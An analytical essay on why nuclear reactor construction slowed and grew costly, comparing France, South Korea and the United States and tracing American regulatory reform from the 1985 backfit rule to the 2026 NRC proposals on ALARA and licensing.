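In *L'énergétique nucléaire*, IAEA officials Char and Csik listed reactor construction starts and openings worldwide for each year up to 1986. They left out projects that owners had since cancelled or suspended, so the early figures understate how many projects began.

| Year | Reactors started | Reactors connected to the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 40 | 15 |
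| 1976 | 29 | 19 |
| 1977 | 15 | 18 |
| 1978 | 21 | 20 |
| 1979 | 21 | 8 |
| 1980 | 23 | 21 |
| 1981 | 12 | 23 |
| 1982 | 20 | 18 |
| 1983 | 20 | 23 |
| 1984 | 10 | 34 |
| 1985 | 13 | 34 |
| 1986 | 1 | 23 |

Reactor construction starts fell by two-thirds between 1975 and 1985. The only start in 1986 was Ikata 3 in Japan. Char and Csik knew of ten projects due to begin in 1987, but expected several to be delayed.

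Reactor construction starts stayed in the low single digits through the 1990s, with three in 1996, according to Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023*. In *An undeclared 'organic' nuclear power phase-out*, Green counted 13 starts from 2001 to 2005 and 50 from 2006 to 2010. There were ten in 2025, nine of them in China, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* counts an eleventh, in Russia.

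Chernobyl stopped little of the reactor construction already under way. A British minister, citing IAEA data in Hansard (1987), said that 157 reactors were under construction at the end of 1985 and 133 a year later. Utilities opened 23 reactors during that year, and Char and Csik knew of only three projects that were suspended or abandoned, two in the United States and one in the Philippines.

Italy provides the best evidence that the accident changed policy. In November 1987, large majorities there voted to end the national government's power to choose a nuclear site over local objections, stop payments to towns that accepted plants, and keep the state electricity company out of nuclear projects abroad. None of the three questions was about closing reactors, but the government took the vote as a rejection of nuclear power. It halted construction at Montalto di Castro and closed the country's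 remaining plants by 1990.

Other European countries had turned away from nuclear power before Chernobyl. In November 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters voted against starting a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. Sweden held a referendum in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot led to an eventual phase-out. Parliament then decided to finish the reactors under construction, build no more and close all twelve by 2010, but six of them still run. West Germany began building its last reactor in 1982, according to Energy Transition, a website on German energy policy. France was still ordering reactors then.

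The accident probably discouraged some new projects after 1986 and made it harder for governments to resume building. But the sharp fall in construction starts during the previous decade must have had other causes, such as slower growth in electricity demand, higher costs and earlier opposition.

### Makarin, Qian and Wang on reactors never built

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, attribute a much larger effect to Chernobyl. They used IAEA data on 34 countries and compared the yearly change in the number of operating reactors before and after the accident. The average country added 0.30 fewer reactors a year afterwards. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, the drop was 0.70. The others showed no drop until the authors adjusted for income or national trends. They calculated the worldwide loss as

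0.301 reactors × 34 countries × 38 years = 389 reactors

The main problem with this estimate is timing. Reactors took many years to build, so most reactors due to open in the late 1980s had been started in the 1970s or early 1980s. Openings peaked in 1984 and 1985, about ten years after construction starts did, and were bound to fall soon afterwards even without an accident. Chernobyl could still have delayed unfinished plants, and *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier summary of the project, attributed the drop to longer construction delays in democracies. But a before-and-after comparison also counts the effects of everything that happened later, including cheap natural gas and the Fukushima accident, as part of Chernobyl's effect.

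The estimate for the United States is especially hard to believe. Makarin and colleagues extend the earlier trend and conclude that the country lost 173 reactors because of Chernobyl. American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978, so the accident could have had that effect only by preventing a huge revival. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a widely read post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, nevertheless said that Chernobyl had ended American reactor construction.

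The study's evidence on politics is more convincing. British members of parliament sponsored by mining unions gave about one extra antinuclear speech every eight months after the accident, compared with other members. They did not speak more often about health or clean air in general, which suggests they were defending coal. In the United States, donations from fossil fuel companies became more closely associated with antinuclear votes in Congress. Total donations from these companies also rose by about 40% in the 1986 election cycle, but that estimate is imprecise, and the cycle began more than a year before the accident. None of this shows how many reactors the lobbying prevented.

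The authors then estimated the harm from burning more fossil fuel. Satellite data from 2001 to 2020 showed that haze over the nearest city fell by more than 15% after a nuclear plant opened. They converted this into 816,000 years of life saved per plant and multiplied by 389 to get about 318 million years of life lost worldwide. Any error in the 389 causes a proportional error in this total. The calculation also appears to mix units, because the 389 are individual reactors but the pollution estimate is for whole plants, which often have several reactors. The authors warn against taking the result literally, and they could not put a value on the accidents avoided by building fewer reactors.

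### The cost of Germany's phase-out

Estimates for reactors that actually closed need fewer assumptions. After Fukushima, Germany shut down eight of its 17 reactors within months and closed the last three in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 version of their study, they estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year, mostly from about 1,100 extra deaths a year caused by air pollution. They lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the version published in 2022.

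Supporters of the phase-out can object that the comparison assumes Germany would have built just as much renewable energy if it had kept its reactors running. German governments promoted wind and solar power partly to replace nuclear power, so the country might have built less of both. The effect on carbon emissions is also uncertain, because the European Union caps emissions from power plants, so higher emissions in Germany could mean lower emissions elsewhere. These objections could reduce the estimate, but while Germany was still burning large amounts of coal, keeping a reactor open could have replaced some of it.

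The closures also removed the risk of an accident and avoided some nuclear waste. The authors considered these benefits much smaller than the costs, but that judgement depends on the probability of a very rare disaster. The figure of 1,100 deaths is, like the Chernobyl estimates, a projection made by multiplying a small increase in risk by a large population. Researchers have better evidence of harm from ordinary levels of air pollution than from very low doses of radiation, so the German figure is probably more reliable.

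## Reactor programmes in France and South Korea

France and South Korea built light-water reactors from American designs and kept starting new reactors after American utilities had stopped. Both countries also had safety regulators, went through the same oil shocks, and knew about the accident at Three Mile Island. Comparing them with the United States therefore gives a rough test of the explanations for the American slowdown.

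### The French programme of 1974

In the 1960s France's atomic research agency, the CEA, promoted its own gas-cooled reactor. The state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), preferred larger American models and won the argument in 1970. After the oil embargo of 1973, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that France would order about 13,000 megawatts of reactors within two years. According to *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009), EDF ordered six reactors between 1970 and 1973, six more in 1974, and then five or six a year until the early 1980s. The programme ended with 58 reactors, which supplied nearly 80% of the country's electricity. Three-quarters of their capacity joined the grid between 1980 and 1990.

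EDF was the only customer and managed construction itself, with thousands of its own engineers. From the mid-1970s it bought every reactor from one manufacturer, Framatome, which built a Westinghouse design under licence. EDF ordered reactors in standard series and saved improvements for the next series. Marcel Boiteux, who ran the company, recalled telling engineers to put their clever ideas on file because "right now, we change nothing".

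The French public had little say in the reactor programme. A commission of officials and industry experts made the main decisions, and the government endorsed them. Protests grew between 1975 and 1977, then faded after some turned violent and it became clear that they would not change the policy. In the 1981 election campaign, François Mitterrand proposed to halt new orders until the country had held a debate and a referendum. After he won, parliament held a two-day debate and construction continued.

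France's safety regulators worked inside the Ministry of Industry or under the CEA's control. Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which they acted independently of the institutions building the reactors. France did not set up an independent regulator until 2006.

French planners overestimated demand just as American utilities did. In 1973 they expected the country to use 750 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000, but it used 430 billion. American utilities cancelled reactors when their forecasts proved too high, while EDF borrowed and kept building. By the early 1980s it owed nearly twice its yearly revenue. The government cut orders to about two reactors a year after 1981 but finished those EDF had begun. France then had so much spare capacity that it exported about a fifth of its nuclear electricity, encouraged people to heat their homes with electricity, and ran many reactors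 below full power. The programme survived the bad forecast because EDF could still raise money, which supports the view that weak finances made the American collapse worse.

### What the French reactors cost

France published almost nothing about the cost of its reactors until 2000. In *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, Grubler (2012) summarised his estimates, based on EDF's yearly construction spending and the dates when work began and ended. He found that the real cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of about 2.5 even without the last four reactors, and by nearly three with them.

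In 2012 the state auditor, the Cour des comptes, published what EDF had spent on each pair of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, compared these figures with Grubler's. The last column of the table below shows the average audited cost of the pairs in each series.

| Series | Reactors | Size (MW) | Months to build | Grubler's estimate (1998 francs per kW) | Audited cost (2010 euros per kW) |
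|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 63 | 4,900 | 874 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 65 | 5,500 | 1,066 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 67 | 6,500 | 1,124 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 78 | 6,900 | 1,276 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 | 8,400 | 1,219 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,450 | 126 | 11,000–13,300 | 1,443 |

Grubler's estimates were close for the early reactors and much too high for the later ones. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that costs rose by a factor of 1.5 between the first pair, at Fessenheim, and the last, at Civaux. This comparison makes the rise look small, because the Chooz pair, of the same N4 design as Civaux, cost almost twice as much as Fessenheim. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, added EDF's figures for engineering costs and found a rise from €920 per kilowatt in 1980 to €2,200 at Chooz in 2000. French costs therefore roughly doubled. The same paper's American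 figures range from €600 per kilowatt for a reactor finished in 1972 to €8,500 for Shoreham.

The audit also weakens part of Grubler's explanation. He mainly blamed EDF's retreat from standardisation, first in the P'4 series, which replaced Westinghouse's components with French ones, and then in the wholly French N4. The N4 fits his account well, but the P'4 reactors cost slightly less than the P4 reactors before them, although they took a year longer to build.

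Grubler thought safety improvements had little effect on cost, because the designers mainly wanted bigger reactors, more French equipment and a model to export. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that reactors with fewer unplanned shutdowns tended to cost more, which suggests that safety did add something to the cost. But their evidence is thin. They had only 29 pairs of reactors, and size, construction time and EDF's experience all increased together, so an ordinary regression could not separate their effects.

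### Whether repeating a design saves money

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel got more variation by combining the French and American data. They estimated that the second reactor of a given model cost 12.4% less than the first if the same firm managed the construction of both. The exact figure is doubtful because the paper also describes its result as a 0.124% saving for each 1% increase in experience, which would mean that doubling experience saves only about 8%.

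A company made no measurable saving from other companies' experience with the same model, and its own experience with different models was associated with longer construction. Many different firms built the four standard American designs, which may explain why the cost of all four kept rising. Costs were also higher where a country had accumulated more nuclear patents. One suggested explanation is that inventors in this industry work mostly on safety, which makes reactors better but more expensive.

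The audited French figures also suggest that repeating a design lowered costs, though not consistently. The first P4 pair, at Paluel, cost €1,531 per kilowatt, and the second pair on the same site cost €1,157. Civaux similarly cost almost a quarter less than Chooz. In the long CP1 series, by contrast, costs ranged from €822 to €1,247 without falling steadily. Most of the savings seem to have come between the first and second pairs of a new design.

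### South Korea and the dispute over international costs

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend", with South Korea as their most striking case.

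*Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) gives South Korea's reactor costs in 2010 dollars. Kori 1, an imported Westinghouse reactor begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt. In 1984 South Korea settled on a standard design, which its state-owned nuclear company built repeatedly. By 1997, when work began on Hanbit 5 and 6, the cost had fallen to $1,690 per kilowatt. Larger reactors begun between 2008 and 2013 cost $1,762 to $2,061 per kilowatt and took 72 to 79 months to build, instead of 50 to 58.

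Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accused Lovering and her co-authors of choosing data selectively, using misleading figures from early experimental plants, and hiding the real cost by leaving out interest. Both sides had a position to defend, since Koomey, Hultman and Grubler had published the earlier studies that found costs rising steeply, and Nordhaus, one of Lovering's co-authors, campaigns for nuclear power.

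The objection that the cost figures exclude interest is correct, but it does little to weaken the Korean result. At a real interest rate of 5%, interest adds about 11% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 33% to the cost of one that takes twelve. Including interest would make South Korea compare more favourably with the United States.

A bigger problem is the lack of independent checks on the numbers. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that independently verified costs from South Korea, Japan and China are largely missing, and the Korean figures came from the company that built the reactors. Unaudited figures can be badly wrong in either direction, as the French audit showed when it changed a threefold rise in costs to nearer a doubling. The size of the Korean fall also depends heavily on one expensive imported plant at the start. South Korea almost certainly avoided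 an American-style escalation, because its short construction times are easy to confirm and high costs usually come with long delays, but it is much less certain that its costs halved.

China's reported costs fell even further. Pielke cites a 2025 study of 58 Chinese reactors by Liu, He, Qiu and Kammen, in which the cost per kilowatt dropped from about $5,180 at Daya Bay, begun in 1987 with French technology, to about $1,300 for the newest Chinese design. They attribute this mainly to Chinese components, which cost about half as much as imported ones. Cheaper components cannot explain the whole drop, since halving every cost at Daya Bay would still leave about $2,590 per kilowatt. Experience, low wages and cheap state finance may account for some of the rest. The Chinese figures need an audit even more than the Korean ones.

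### Shared faults and forged certificates

Reactors with the same design can have the same defect. In late 2021 EDF found corrosion cracks in emergency cooling pipes at Civaux. It shut all four N4 reactors and soon found similar cracks at Penly, a P'4 plant. The inspections and repairs added to maintenance that the pandemic had delayed. French nuclear output fell by more than a fifth in 2022, and the country imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over forty years. The 900-megawatt reactors, which have a different pipe layout, were much less vulnerable, so the differences between series that Grubler blamed for higher costs kept the problem from affecting the whole fleet.

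When reactors share a standard design, owners can learn of a possible fault from its discovery at another plant, and engineers can use the same repair at all of them. But a country that gets most of its electricity from a few designs may have to choose between running reactors that might share a fault and going short of power.

In November 2012, South Korea's nuclear company disclosed that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts, and it shut Hanbit 5 and 6 to replace them. These two reactors were the cheapest in the Korean data, but the fraud does not explain their low construction cost because the suppliers delivered the parts after the reactors opened. In 2013, investigators found that test results for safety-related control cables were also false. Replacing the cables meant closing more reactors and delaying others under construction. Prosecutors charged about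 a hundred people, including a former head of the nuclear company.

American builders complained about the cost of documenting every part. The Korean case shows why regulators want those documents, but also that documents alone prove little if the people who write them, check them and buy the parts do business with one another and have reasons to ignore problems. A single state-owned buyer with a small circle of suppliers can build quickly, but few outsiders are in a position to notice fraud.

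### Flamanville 3

In December 2007, EDF began building Flamanville 3, in Normandy, the first French reactor to use a new design called the EPR. EDF expected construction to cost €3.3 billion and the reactor to join the grid in mid-2012. The reactor started its first chain reaction in September 2024, by which time the construction cost had reached €13.2 billion, four times the original estimate after inflation. That is about €8,000 per kilowatt, more than three times the cost of Chooz. With financing and other expenses, the Cour des comptes' *La filière EPR* (2025) puts the total at €23.7 billion in 2023 prices.

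*La filière EPR*, an earlier audit report published by the Cour des comptes in 2020, blames a rushed start. EDF and the reactor manufacturer Areva, both state-controlled, were competing to lead EPR sales, and each began building a plant before finishing the detailed design. EDF allowed 54 months for construction, although reactors completed worldwide in the late 1990s had taken an average of 121. It budgeted 5 million hours of engineering and needed 22 million. Engineers made about 4,500 changes during construction, and EDF had no proper project team until 2015.

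About fifteen years had also passed since EDF began building Civaux 2, and the industry had lost skills without realising it. Contractors could not weld certain pipes to the exceptionally high standard that EDF itself had chosen. People in the industry knew about the faulty welds in 2013, but EDF did not tell the regulator until 2017. Repairing one group of them cost about €1.5 billion.

France's regulator had become independent by then, and it briefly stopped work at Flamanville in 2008 over the quality of concrete and steelwork. The overrun seems to have come more from poor preparation and builders being out of practice than from the new regulator. Areva's EPR at Olkiluoto in Finland, under a different regulator, also cost about four times its first estimate and opened thirteen years late. Two EPRs at Taishan in China, where companies had been building reactors continuously, started later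 than Flamanville and opened in 2018 and 2019. Safety rules also contributed, because French and German engineers had made the EPR more complicated partly to meet stricter requirements after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

EDF now plans six reactors of a simplified design, the EPR2. Between early 2022 and late 2023, its cost estimate rose by 30%, to €67.4 billion in 2020 prices before interest, while the design was unfinished. The estimate assumes that the second pair will cost 23% less than the first. Second pairs at Paluel and Civaux saved about that much, but they followed soon after the first pairs, and EDF's engineers had years of recent practice.

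### Which explanations survive

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel also compared construction times in six countries. Their index of similarity adds up the squared shares of each model under construction. It equals 1 if all the reactors are of one model and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two.

| Country | Reactors | Average years to build | Similarity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 50 | 4.1 | 0.34 |
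| South Korea | 23 | 4.9 | 0.67 |
| France | 58 | 6.5 | 0.47 |
| Canada | 22 | 7.1 | 0.36 |
| United Kingdom | 17 | 8.6 | 0.86 |
| United States | 98 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

Standardisation alone does not ensure fast construction. Britain had the least variety in reactor designs but took nearly as long to build as the United States, while Japan built fastest with a fairly mixed set. The study still found that, after allowing for other differences between countries, less variety went with shorter construction times.

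Fragmented ownership remains a partial explanation. Experience helped only when the same firm built the same model again, and dozens of American utilities with different contractors had few chances to do that. A large state-owned company could also keep building through a slump. Japan fits this explanation less well, because it had several private utilities and still built quickly, although Pielke reports that its costs rose after the 1970s.

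Builders' lack of recent practice explains much of what went wrong at Flamanville, but it cannot explain why reactor costs rose in the United States in the 1970s, when builders had more reactors under way than ever before.

Unstable regulation explains the American slowdown much better than regulation as such, since France and South Korea licensed similar reactors and kept building them. EDF, the French utility, added safety improvements from one series of reactors to the next, while American regulators often imposed them on half-built plants. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that construction took longer in the United States after the Three Mile Island accident, but that the accident had no significant effect on construction times in France.

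This comparison cannot show whether a strict regulator could have been equally stable. French rules stayed steady partly because the regulators answered to the same government that wanted the reactors built. The United States had abandoned that arrangement in 1975 because it no longer trusted it. France had no serious accident under that system, but it is unclear how much of its speed came from good planning and how much from the lack of anyone in a position to object.

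## Attempts to loosen American nuclear regulation, 1985 to 2026

The NRC first seriously limited its own power to add requirements in 1985, when most reactors from the construction boom were finished or nearly finished. Since then, Congress, several presidents and the agency itself have tried to make reactors easier to license. Companies have started and finished only two power reactors under the revised rules, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, so there is little direct evidence on whether looser rules revive construction.

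### The backfit rule

A backfit is a change that a regulator requires in a plant it has already approved. Backfits had accounted for a large part of the earlier growth in costs. The AEC adopted a rule on them in 1970 but seldom applied it. Under the 1985 version, NRC staff who want a change must show in a written analysis that it would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost to the owner.

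The NRC can skip this test if a plant is breaking existing rules, or if the change is needed for "adequate protection" of the public, the minimum the Atomic Energy Act requires. The 1985 text left unclear whether the agency could consider cost when deciding what adequate protection meant. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, and in 1987 a federal appeals court struck the rule down for that reason. The NRC reissued it in 1988 with the exception stated explicitly, and the same court upheld it in 1989.

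For a simplified example, suppose a new valve would cut the chance of a large radioactive release by one in 100,000 per year. Such a release would give the surrounding population a total dose of 5 million person-rem, and the plant has 30 years left to run. The valve then prevents, on average,

5,000,000 × (1/100,000) × 30 = 1,500 person-rem

In the 1980s the NRC valued each person-rem avoided at $1,000, which puts the valve's benefit at $1.5 million. The agency could require the valve if it cost $1 million but not if it cost $5 million. At the NRC's more recent value of $5,200 per person-rem, the benefit is $7.8 million, so the agency could require the valve even at $5 million. The result depends just as heavily on the one-in-100,000 probability, and estimates of the probability of rare accidents can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

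The rule affected what the NRC did after the Fukushima accident. In 2012 its staff recommended filters on the emergency vents of 31 boiling-water reactors, at roughly $15 million each, so that operators could release pressure without releasing much radioactive material. The staff's calculations did not show that the benefit exceeded the cost, but they argued that an extra layer of defence was worth having anyway. The commissioners ordered stronger vents without filters, and in 2015 they dropped the idea of requiring them. Owners can call this a sensible refusal to spend money on a tiny risk, though critics can reply that the calculation was falsely precise about probabilities nobody knows.

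### The safety goals of 1986

The backfit rule left open how safe a reactor had to be before the NRC should stop looking for improvements. In August 1986 the agency answered with two numerical goals. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first limit is

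0.001 × (5/10,000) = 5 in 10 million per year

The goal for early deaths applies to the average person living within a mile of the plant. If 1,000 people live that close, it allows one early death every 2,000 years. The cancer limit works out to about 2 in a million per year for people within ten miles.

These are aims for the regulations as a whole, and a plant does not lose its licence for missing them. The staff use them to screen proposed backfits, and usually do not pursue one if the plant's estimated risk is already far below the goals.

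The goals cover only deaths. Nobody received a quickly fatal dose of radiation from the Fukushima accident, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. A plant could meet both goals and still have a fair chance of a similar accident.

### The combined licence and Vogtle

In 1989 the NRC introduced the combined licence, a single approval to build and run a plant. Congress wrote it into law in 1992, but no utility used it until after a 2005 Act offered loan guarantees, tax credits and insurance against licensing delays. Companies then applied to build more than 25 reactors, and the NRC eventually licensed 14. The owners started building four, two at Vogtle and two at the Summer plant in South Carolina, and finished only the two at Vogtle. Cheap shale gas and flat demand for electricity after the 2008 recession had removed the case for building most of the others.

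Georgia Power and its partners applied for the licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. They had chosen the AP1000, a Westinghouse design the NRC had certified in 2006. The licence worked as its supporters had hoped. Opponents got no second chance to contest the whole plant, and no county could block it as Suffolk County had blocked Shoreham. In August 2022 the NRC let Vogtle 3 load fuel after the builders had met 398 criteria set ten years earlier.

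| | Plan in 2012 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 opens | April 2016 | July 2023 |
| Vogtle 4 opens | April 2017 | April 2024 |
| Total cost, with financing | About $14 billion | About $35 billion |

The final cost comes to nearly $16,000 per kilowatt. Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017, and that July the owners of the Summer reactors abandoned them after spending about $9 billion.

Regulation caused some of the trouble. In 2009, eight years after the September 11 attacks, the NRC required designers of new reactors to show that a plant could survive the impact of a large airliner. Westinghouse redesigned the shield building, the outer structure around the containment, using steel plates filled with concrete. The NRC found the company's first analysis of the new walls inadequate and did not certify the amended design until the end of 2011. Certification was supposed to settle a design,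 but this one changed after it was certified and before anyone in the United States had built it.

China's first four AP1000s provide a rough test of how much the aircraft rule mattered, because they followed the earlier design, without the strengthened shield building. The first still opened nearly five years late, and the four had trouble with the cooling pumps and with engineering that Westinghouse had not finished. The aircraft rule therefore probably explains only a small part of what happened at Vogtle.

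Starting construction before Westinghouse had completed the detailed design did more damage. Certification covers a reactor's safety features but not every pipe support and weld. A factory in Louisiana was supposed to deliver large sections of the plant ready to install, but they arrived late and with defects. The combined licence made such problems harder to fix, because builders needed the NRC's permission to depart from many of the certified details. In 2012 the steel reinforcement for Vogtle 3's foundation did not match the licensed design, and the builders could not pour the first concrete until March 2013. The owners later requested well over a hundred licence amendments.

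NRC inspectors also caught real mistakes. In 2021 they found that builders had not properly separated the cables for backup safety systems, the same weakness that the Browns Ferry fire had exposed in 1975, and workers had to redo much of the wiring. The new licence removed the risk that a regulator would refuse to let a finished plant run, but the project lacked a finished design and a workforce that had built a reactor before, as did EDF's project at Flamanville.

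### Low doses of radiation

Until recently, reformers had little success in changing the rules on radiation. These rest on the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the name for the assumption, used earlier for Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, that every dose adds a proportional risk of cancer. The rate used there is equivalent to 5% per sievert, a unit equal to 100 rem. If a million people each receive 1 millisievert, or 100 millirem, the model predicts

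1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50 deaths

It also predicts 50 deaths if 10,000 people each receive 100 millisieverts. If doses below 10 millisieverts were harmless, there would be no deaths in the first case but still up to 50 in the second.

Critics of LNT point out that cells repair damaged DNA, so a dose spread over years may do less harm than the same dose received at once. Supporters reply that the human data aren't good enough to show where a threshold would lie. The NRC reviewed the question between 2015 and 2021 and kept the model.

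If every dose carries some risk, so do doses below the legal limit. The NRC therefore also requires companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Its 1975 rule on routine releases from power plants defined "reasonably" by cost, requiring companies to add equipment as long as it cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem it prevented. The million people in the example receive 100,000 person-rem between them, so a company would have had to spend up to $100 million to prevent that exposure, or $2 million for each predicted death.

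### Devanney's argument against ALARA

In *Nuclear is Too Costly*, Devanney argues that the word "reasonably" in ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") sets no limit in practice, because any exposure is unacceptable if the plant can afford to reduce it further. Suppose a reactor can make electricity for 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and a coal plant for 7 cents. A regulator who thinks this way can demand 2 cents' worth of extra protection before the reactor becomes too expensive to run. If engineers then cut the reactor's basic cost to 4 cents, the regulator can demand 3 cents' worth. Costs rise until nuclear power has no advantage left, and investors have no reason to pay for better technology.

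Devanney notes in *There are only tradeoffs, part 2* that reactors still turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, as they did sixty years ago. This is weak evidence for the argument, because water temperature limits a light-water reactor's efficiency whatever the regulator does. Devanney's *Why Nuclear Power has been a Flop* (2020) makes the case at book length, and Crawford (2021), who writes about technological progress, summarizes the book at length.

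One of Devanney's examples comes from a government laboratory in Idaho, where slightly radioactive water dripped onto a road. Workers dug up the contaminated strip and sent it for expensive burial. A contractor then repaved the road with local slag that turned out to be more radioactive than the material they had removed. Devanney blames officials who spend other people's money. The cleanup is a good example of waste, but the road did not belong to a power plant and the NRC did not regulate it.

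The written rule sets the price of preventing a dose regardless of what the plant can afford, so a cheaper reactor would face the same requirement as an expensive one, contrary to Devanney's description. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists makes a similar point in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026), saying that people wrongly believe ALARA requires the lowest possible dose at any cost. But practice may differ from the text. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, says in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) that people drove doses as low as possible and "the 'reasonable' part got lost".

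Even if Caffrey is right, ALARA is a poor explanation for the cost of American reactors. Regulators around the world have adopted it, including in countries that built reactors much more cheaply. It governs radiation exposure in normal operation, whereas most of the expensive requirements of the 1970s were meant to prevent or contain accidents. Devanney's mechanism should have stopped raising costs once reactors cost as much as their competitors, but American reactors went on to cost far more.

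Devanney could answer that rules are easy to add and hard to remove, so costs stay high when coal or gas gets cheaper. He could also say that he objects to the whole attitude behind ALARA, including its effect on accident rules. That broader argument is more plausible, because a regulator that takes the blame for accidents but not for plants nobody builds has a reason to be too cautious. But it doesn't show that deleting ALARA would make reactors much cheaper, and the NRC's own estimate suggests that it would not. The agency expects its proposal to delete ALARA to save the industry $9.53 million a year, which is about $100,000 for each of 94 reactors, or roughly a thousandth of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

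### The ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300

By the 2020s, reformers had also begun to complain that the NRC's procedures suited large light-water reactors and the companies that already owned them. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million preparing its first application for design certification. The NRC took about six years to review and certify the design, finishing in January 2023. In November 2023, NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled the first plant because its estimated cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion and too few customers had signed up. The case supports the complaint about licensing but also shows that a certified design can fail for other reasons.

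In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which both houses of Congress had passed by large majorities. It cut the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews and set a schedule of about two years for some applications that reuse a licensed design at an existing site. Congress also told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, objected that Congress was turning the agency into a cheerleader for the industry, as the AEC had been.

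President Trump went much further on May 23, 2025. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to decide on any application to build and run a new reactor within 18 months, and to finish revising all its regulations by November 2026. It also directed the agency to "reconsider reliance" on LNT and ALARA and to consider fixed radiation limits, as quoted by the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Another order signed the same day set a target of ten new large reactors under construction by 2030.

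Reviews had begun to speed up before the Act and the order. In December 2023 the NRC approved construction of Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee, about two years after the company applied. In December 2025 it finished its safety review of TerraPower's planned plant in Wyoming, about a year and a half after accepting the application. Both companies used the old two-step procedure. Regulators can evidently work faster without lowering safety standards if they have a good application and enough staff.

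### The rules of 2026

Most of the changes under the order were still proposals in the autumn of 2026.

| Subject | Main change | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration reactors | Applicants can rely on earlier government approvals and tests | Final, October |
| Expert committee | Reviews concentrate on new designs and important safety questions | Announced in November, not yet in effect |
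| Microreactors | Separate licensing rules for very small reactors and others of similar risk | Proposed, May |
| Radiation protection | ALARA removed, dose limits kept | Proposed, July |
| Licensing, oversight and siting | A 553-page revision | Proposed, July |
| Existing and new plants | Changes to earthquake rules, control-room staffing and reporting | Proposed, September |

The October rule was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC completed under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). It covers designs that the Energy Department or the War Department has already authorised as demonstration reactors. An applicant can cite that approval but must explain how it satisfies the NRC's rules and account for anything that has changed, such as the site or the hazards around it. The order had directed the NRC to consider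 only new risks, not those the other departments had already dealt with. But the NRC kept the requirement that each applicant show compliance, and clarified it after receiving 136 comments.

The value of this shortcut depends on how thorough the first approval was. The Energy Department both promotes nuclear power and authorises these demonstration reactors, so it has the same conflict of interest that led Congress to split the AEC.

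The November rule narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts who warned in 1956 that they knew too little to vouch for a breeder reactor near Detroit. The committee would concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technology and other significant safety issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change. The rule takes effect 75 days after publication, so late January 2027 at the earliest, unless the NRC receives significant objections. A design like the Detroit breeder would still get a full review, but a familiar design with an unnoticed flaw might not. The AEC's trouble with large light-water reactors began with changes that seemed only to make the reactors bigger.

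According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), one of the September proposals would revise how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants, the subject of the backfit rule.

The radiation proposal attracted the most criticism. The NRC kept LNT, although Trump had called it flawed, because it found no accepted alternative that was ready to use. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks keeping LNT will make the rule easier to defend in court, because little new evidence has appeared since the agency's last review. But the NRC also argued that LNT leads companies to be overly cautious at low doses, and proposed to delete ALARA for that reason. The dose limits would stay at 100 millirem a year for the public and 5,000 for workers. Plants would not have to reduce public doses that were already below 25 millirem, and could weigh the cost of reducing doses between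 25 and 100.

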